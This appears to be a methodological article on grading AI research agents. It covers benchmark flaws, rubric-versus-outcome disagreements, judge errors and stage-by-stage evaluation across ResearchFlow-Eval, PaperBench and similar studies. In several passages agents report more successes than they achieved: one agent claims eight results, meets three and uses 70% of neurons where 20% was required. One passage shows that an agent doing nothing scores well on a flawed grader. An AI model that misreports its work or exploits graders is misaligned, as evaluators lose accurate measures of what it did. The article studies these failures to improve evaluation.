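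In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The grader passes an agent on these tasks if the booking records stay the same, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o. A rubric that required the agent to look up the rules and explain the refusal would correctly give the inactive agent a much lower score.

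KernelBench is closer to machine learning research. Agents write kernels, small programs that run calculations on a GPU, and the benchmark compares each kernel's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues rechecked one published set of kernels under other conditions and found that the original test had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

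Outcome checks can also become too strict over time. In a section of OSWorld that tests web browser use, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

### Reviewing a sample of the disagreements

Like an LLM judge, an outcome check has a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 submissions work, and the check passes 28 of those and 6 of the 60 that don't work, for a pass rate of 34%. A rubric that correctly gave high scores to only the 40 working submissions would disagree with the check on 18 submissions and appear inflated by 6 percentage points. The disagreement alone would not show which method was wrong.

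Graders can find out by having people review a sample:

1. Before grading, write down what counts as a high rubric score, a pass and a working submission. Then apply both methods to the same files.
2. Take a random sample from each of the four groups, with a larger share from the groups where the methods disagree.
3. Have at least two people run the code for each submission without seeing either grade. Include some known good submissions to measure how strict the reviewers are.
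4. Record the cause of each disagreement, such as a near miss, a faulty test or a judge's error. For near misses, estimate the repair time as well.
5. Scale the findings in each sample up to the size of its group.

Graders reviewing submissions can adapt the questions that Nadgir and colleagues asked. They asked whether an agent that failed had in fact solved the task, and whether one that passed had followed the wrong process or made the wrong calculation. For every task, they also asked whether the agent could have read the answer from an existing file.

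Here is an invented example with 200 submissions:

| Rubric score and outcome | Submissions | Reviewed | Found to work | Estimated number that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, pass | 50 | 20 | 18 | 45 |
| High, fail | 40 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Low, pass | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Low, fail | 100 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

Of the 200 submissions, the rubric gave high scores to 90 (45%) and the outcome check passed 60 (30%). The review suggests that about 70 submissions (35%) work, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 points. The rubric therefore overstates the success rate by about 10 points when measured against the review, compared with 15 when measured against the outcome check. The outcome check may understate the rate by about 5 points, but that difference is within the margin of error.

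More than half of the variance in this estimate comes from the large group with low scores and failed checks. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss that uncertainty, along with an estimated five working submissions that both methods rejected and an estimated five bad ones that both accepted.

Graders should publish the whole table, how they drew the samples, the margin of error and the causes of disagreement. If they find a faulty test, they should correct it and regrade every agent. Zhu and colleagues recommend estimating how much any flaw that can't be fixed affects the score. Eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

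### How far this applies to machine learning research

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software work, including both METR studies, OpenAI's audits, and Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison of rubrics with tests. τ-bench covers customer service. CORE-Bench covers research, but agents rerun existing code, and only a third of the tasks in its corrected version come from computer science. KernelBench tests a specialised part of machine learning engineering, and RECLAIM tests the reproduction of machine learning papers. None of these studies applies both a PaperBench-style rubric and a separate outcome check to the same machine learning replications.

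The software results show that an outcome check can be wrong by tens of points in either direction. They can't show how large the error is for replications, because some of its sources are different. For example, a software test usually gives the same answer every time, but training a model twice with different random seeds can give different results.

Suppose a method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the paper and the agent each report one run. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If the outcome check accepts only results within 1 point of the paper's, it will reject a faithful replication 48% of the time. Widening the limit to 3 points lowers that to about 3%. But if the new method improves accuracy by only 2 points, the wider limit will usually also accept results from an agent that ran the old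 method by mistake.

Graders can avoid much of this problem by having the agent run both methods with several seeds and checking the difference between their averages. This takes more computing time, and a flawed experiment can still pass the check. For example, if the agent tuned the new method more carefully than the old one, the difference could match the paper's for the wrong reason. A rubric criterion about fair tuning might catch that fault.

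## Judging whether a reported gap is real

Studies of research agents often conclude that agents do well on the parts but fail the whole. The agents may really be unable to combine the parts, or the grading may have raised one score or lowered the other. Readers can check by asking six questions in order:

1. Are both scores on one scale? An average of partial credit and a pass rate differ even for identical work, so convert both to averages or both to pass rates before subtracting.
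2. Do they cover the same tasks and attempts? Suppose an agent finishes 40 of 100 projects and averages 80% for analysis on those 40. If unfinished projects count as zero, its average is 32%.
3. What evidence did each point require? A plan can earn full marks as a document, but a result needs a completed experiment.
4. How did the graders combine the points? Weights, pass marks and all-criteria rules can each create or hide a gap.
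5. How accurate was the judge on each part? If it was lenient on one part and accurate on another, the difference between the scores is wrong.
6. Did anyone also test each part with sound inputs? In an end-to-end run, an agent can fail a late stage because of a mistake it made in an early one.

A gap is probably real if it remains after checks on scale, sample, evidence, arithmetic and judging. Tests with sound inputs then help explain it.

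### A research project in seven stages

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a complete research project based on a published paper that the agents didn't see. That published paper describes a way to decode movement from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change from one session to the next. Each agent received a short research brief, the data, one GPU and up to 72 hours.

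The project has seven stages. The first four are literature review, research claims, method design and experiment planning, which make up "design and planning". The last three are experimental execution, results analysis and paper writing.

Before any agent started, the researchers fixed ten claims that the project had to establish. Four concern the method, including one that reordering the neurons changes the decoder's output by at most 0.00001. The other six concern results, such as beating every listed baseline on all three subjects. An LLM judge rated 99 rubric items from 0 to 4, and a program converted the ratings to percentages and averaged them. The judge also decided whether each claim met its criterion, but those verdicts didn't count towards the score.

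Each agent did the project twice, and two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded every run. These are the averages over all nine agents:

| Part | Score | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 60.9 | Literature review 70.1, research claims 51.7, method design 70.1, experiment planning 51.6 |
| Experimental execution | 42.2 | Module development 56.8, code execution 41.8, result quality 26.8, claim completion 43.3 |
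| Analysis and writing | 45.7 | Results analysis 45.9, paper writing 45.6 |

Jiang and colleagues call the shortfall in execution the "execution gap". This gap is a comparison between two parts of the same run, so the number of claims that met their criteria is a better measure of end-to-end success.

The scores in the table are all averages of partial credit, so subtracting one from another makes sense. The claim count is a pass rate and needs separate treatment. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 judged that 14 of 90 claims (16%) met their criteria, but it gave the same work an average claim-completion score of 40.8. Much of that difference comes from partial credit for unfinished claims.

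The same rating can also mean different things in different parts. An agent that properly runs an experiment whose result contradicts the claim gets 3 out of 4 for claim completion but only 1 for result quality. If it wrote and ran everything perfectly but got negative results on every claim, it would score (100 + 100 + 75 + 25) / 4 = 75 for execution. A complete experiment plan can score 100 even if the experiment would fail. Part of the gap between module development (56.8) and result quality (26.8) may therefore reflect differences in the rating criteria.

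The planning and execution scores come from the same runs. One agent, AutoResearchClaw, broke down at the same point in both of its runs, but leaving it out narrows the gap only from 18.7 to about 18.3 points.

The four components of execution have equal weights. Counting only module development and code execution would shrink the gap between planning and execution to 11.6 points, and counting only the other two would widen it to 25.9. Execution stays behind either way because all four components score below planning's 60.9. But module development scored higher than experiment planning, so the agents weren't better at every kind of planning than at every kind of execution.

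Evidence matters most for the agents' own reports. In the first run, four agents each reported success on eight claims, but Claude Opus 5 found that at most four of any agent's claims met their criteria. One of these agents, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, met the criteria for only three. For one failed claim, it chose its own baselines, and its decoder still lost to one of them on one subject. Another claim required a test with only 20% of the neurons, but the agent used 70%.

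### How far the verdict depends on the judge

Jiang and colleagues compared their two judges with each other but not with human graders, so nobody can calculate the judges' error rates or correct the scores for them. The four sets of grades at least show which findings depend on the choice of judge:

| Judge and run | Design and planning | Execution | Difference | Claims met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
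| Claude Opus 5, first run | 61.6 | 43.0 | 18.7 | 14 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5, second run | 65.6 | 51.0 | 14.5 | 16 of 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra, first run | 58.1 | 38.4 | 19.7 | 5 of 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra, second run | 58.2 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 9 of 90 |

Execution scores lower than planning in every row, and the judges ranked the agents almost identically. But they disagreed widely about how often the agents succeeded. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 as judge found nearly three times as many claims met as GPT-6 Astra did. It credited Codex running GPT-6 Astra with four claims, while the GPT-6 Astra judge credited the same work with none. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that few claims succeeded, but not that the share was 16% rather than 6%.

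Some of Claude Opus 5's grades also contradict each other. In the second run, it gave Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol full marks for result quality and claim completion on all ten claims, but decided that only three claims met their criteria. It did the same for Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The rating scale reserves a 4 for claims that meet their criteria, so with three claims met, the highest possible score for claim completion is:

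(3 × 4 + 7 × 3) / 40 = 82.5%

Either the ratings or the verdicts must be wrong. The other judge gave each of these two runs 30% for result quality, which suggests the ratings were too high. If so, the error narrowed the gap. Codex running GPT-6 Astra was rated about 99 for execution and about 86 for planning, the only case in that set of grades where execution scored higher.

### Runs with sound inputs

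Jiang and colleagues also tested three of the agents one stage at a time to find out how much early mistakes affected later stages. Each stage began in a fresh workspace with documents describing the original researchers' work up to that point. An agent starting on execution, for example, received the paper's claims, method and experiment plan instead of its own.

Execution scores rose by 19.5 points for Codex running GPT-5.5, 31.4 for Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and 18.9 for Kimi Code running K3. Planning scores rose too, so the change in the gap is more informative than the change in execution alone. The planning scores in this table apply the benchmark's weights to the published stage scores:

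| Agent | End to end: planning / execution | Gap | Stage by stage: planning / execution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 55.7 / 40.5 | 15 points | 77.2 / 60.1 | 17 points |
| Claude Code | 69.2 / 52.5 | 17 points | 72.6 / 83.9 | −11 points |
| Kimi Code | 64.2 / 57.9 | 6 points | 73.0 / 76.8 | −4 points |

With sound inputs, Claude Code and Kimi Code scored higher on execution than on planning, so their original gaps can't come simply from being unable to run experiments or from a rubric that is always harsher on execution. Codex's gap stayed about the same because better inputs helped its planning as much as its execution. Across the three agents, two runs and two judges, the number of claims met rose from 23 to 70 out of 120.

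This is good evidence that mistakes inherited from earlier stages are a real part of the gap. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how one such mistake spread. An agent comparing weather forecasts repaired a crash in its error calculation but left a divisor of 121 that should have been 240. This inflated every error by a factor of √(240 / 121), or about 1.41, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. The comparison between the two forecasting systems was still correct because the same factor applied to both. The agent never caught the mistake when reviewing its own work, so it remained in the final number.

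But besides improving the inputs, the stage-by-stage runs gave the agent the success criteria for the paper's claims and the paper's experiment plan, which named the right baselines. In an end-to-end run, the agent wrote its own claims and could lose points for a sensible experiment that differed from the paper's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may undervalue valid alternatives. Some of the gain may therefore come from the agent being told what the rubrics reward.

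Agents may also do better because they have only one stage to think about at a time. In the first run, Codex spent 0.3 hours on the project end to end and 1.2 hours stage by stage, so extra effort could explain some of its improvement. Claude Code improved the most while using less time and fewer tokens, so extra effort probably doesn't explain its gain.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors inherited from earlier stages from the difficulty of handling all the stages at once. The pipeline analyses videos of fruit flies in seven stages, from tracking the flies to testing statistically whether activating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. The researchers compared the agents' outputs with human labels and scientists' own solutions, so a lenient LLM judge can't explain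 the results.

They took the code that the agents had written for the final stage during end-to-end runs and gave it correct inputs. A score of 1 is a pass, and each figure is an average of three trials:

| Test of the final stage | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did only this stage | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| End to end | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| End to end, with correct fly tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
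| End to end, with all inputs correct | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Correcting the final stage's inputs eliminated most of Claude Code's shortfall there and all of Codex's, so most of the shortfall came from errors in earlier stages. Correcting only the fly tracking barely helped, because other early stages had also gone wrong.

However, agents also did worse on three other stages in the end-to-end runs, even though Horstmann and colleagues tested those stages independently of earlier outputs. For two of them, nearly half the model files that agents submitted broke the required format, which didn't happen when agents had only one stage to do. Claude Code also trained its networks for less time. These results suggest that the workload was part of the problem. A benchmark can separate the effects of workload and faulty inputs by rerunning the agent's end-to-end code with correct inputs and also having the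 agent redo each stage separately.

The ResearchFlow-Eval results come from only two source papers, with two runs per agent on each. The second paper is about time-series forecasting, and the detailed scores cover one run and one judge. Execution again trailed planning, by 41.8 to 66.9, and eight agents together met 25 of 88 claims. But two agents accounted for 19 of the 25. Codex met all eleven of its claims with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with the newer GPT-6 Astra. With so much variation, one run is weak evidence of how good an agent is.

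Each stage has its own rubric, so scores of 60 for planning and 40 for execution don't mean an agent is 20 points better at planning. The planning rubric could be easier. Comparing scores for the same stage with and without sound inputs avoids this problem because the rubric stays the same.

### The gap between code and results on PaperBench

On PaperBench, o1 with the iterative scaffold earned 43.3% of the available credit for code and 0% for matching results. Both scores cover the same submissions. The rubric's weights can't create this gap, because o1 earned nothing on any Result Match leaf.

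Starace and colleagues required much less evidence for code, which only had to look correct, than for results, which had to come from the reproduction run. Their LLM judge was also much more accurate at grading results than at grading code.

The lack of matching results must be real, because a judge that wrongly rejected many good results would hardly have agreed so well with human graders on those leaves. But this doesn't prove that the agent lacked the skill to get matching results. The agent might have run out of time, or stopped after writing the code without trying to run the full experiments.

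Grading errors could have raised the code score. If the judge recognised 85% of correct code and wrongly passed 25% of incorrect code, about 13 points of the gap would be inflation. Grading errors could explain the whole gap only if the submissions met none of the code criteria and the judge still passed 43% of them. That is hard to believe, because the same judge gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only 5% for code. Some of the gap is therefore almost certainly real, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

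People could measure the inflation by running a random sample of the code that earned points. If a component is hard to test alone, they could put it into the original authors' working program, or replace it with the authors' version and rerun the agent's submission. If the replacement makes the submission's results match the original ones, the agent's component was at fault, and any points the judge gave for it were probably undeserved.

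Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to test agents in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They removed functions from the working code of four machine learning papers and asked agents to rewrite them, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the originals. The software was already set up and the agents knew which command to run, so most failures probably came from the agents' code.

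Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 36.5% of tasks with one missing function and 9.6% of tasks with two. If it had an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right, it would succeed on 13.3% (0.365²) of tasks with two, so most of the drop is expected from having to get both right. Kim and colleagues also found that agents repaired crashed code in 29.1% of runs but reached correct code in only 18.6%, which means roughly a third of the repaired programs still gave wrong answers.

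Evaluators could test execution separately by giving PaperBench agents the correct code and asking them to run the experiments. An agent that succeeds with that code but fails from scratch probably has a coding problem. If it fails in both cases, it may be unable to manage long experiments or may need more computing time. Giving it more time would help show which.

The early-2025 scores can't show whether the gap persists. *AgentTime* (2026) lists PaperBench totals of 31.8% to 40.1% for three recent models, based on at most nine runs each, but a total doesn't show how much credit came from code. Totals also depend on the judge. In the same paper, a newer judge agreed with OpenAI's o3 on 97% of leaves on two submissions, but scored one submission 5.6 points lower overall and the other 0.7 points higher. A few disagreements about heavily weighted leaves can shift the total this much.

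*PaperBenchX*, which covers sciences other than machine learning, provides better evidence about current agents. The ten agents it tested averaged 62.7% for building the scientific model, 61.8% for running it and 42.9% for showing that the results support the paper's claim. All the evidence for these scores came from a rerun on a clean machine, so untested code is unlikely to explain the gap.

Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 reached the benchmark's 90% pass mark. The gap is partly due to the pass mark itself. Judging from the published averages, validation is worth about two thirds of the points, so an attempt with exactly 80% on the other two parts would need 95% on validation to pass. But the 304 attempts averaged only 58.4% on validation, so most of them probably fell well short of any reasonable pass mark.

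Judge error could still contribute to the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten models tested, alone graded every criterion that needed scientific interpretation. The researchers checked each rubric with successful, partly successful and invalid submissions before using it, though.

### What a benchmark report should publish

The published stage scores and ratings from ResearchFlow-Eval made it possible to recalculate the gaps and find the contradictory grades. A report should include enough detail for others to do the same:

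- the score for each part and for the whole, for every task and attempt, including crashes and refusals;
- every leaf verdict and its weight, so that readers can try other scoring rules and pass marks;
- the rubrics, the judge's instructions, its exact model version and the files it could see;
- counts of the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts against human labels, separately for each part and each agent;
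- the judge's scores for complete, empty and deliberately broken submissions;
- scores from runs with sound inputs, with a list of everything else that changed, such as time limits or access to the success criteria;
- the results of human checks on submissions where the rubric and the outcome check disagreed, and on some where they agreed;
- the submissions and logs, so that other people can rerun and regrade them.

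Publishing an entire benchmark can make it useless for testing future agents, which might learn the answers in training. *PaperBenchX* released one task from each of its twelve research areas, with rubrics and scoring details, and kept the other 81 hidden. Readers can inspect the grading method, but they have to trust that the hidden tasks are of similar quality.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on 110 tasks in a game engine, shows that many of these checks are practical. Its researchers regraded all 1,210 submissions, and every verdict stayed the same. They confirmed that every reference solution passed and tested the grader on deliberately broken copies of those solutions. For 819 of the 821 submissions that ran but failed a test, they could name a requirement that the agent had missed. Two experts also reviewed 195 submissions, including 30 that both examined independently.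 The benchmark's fixed software tests made perfect repeatability easier to achieve than it would be with an LLM judge. Researchers who use an LLM judge should publish how often its verdicts change when it regrades the same work.
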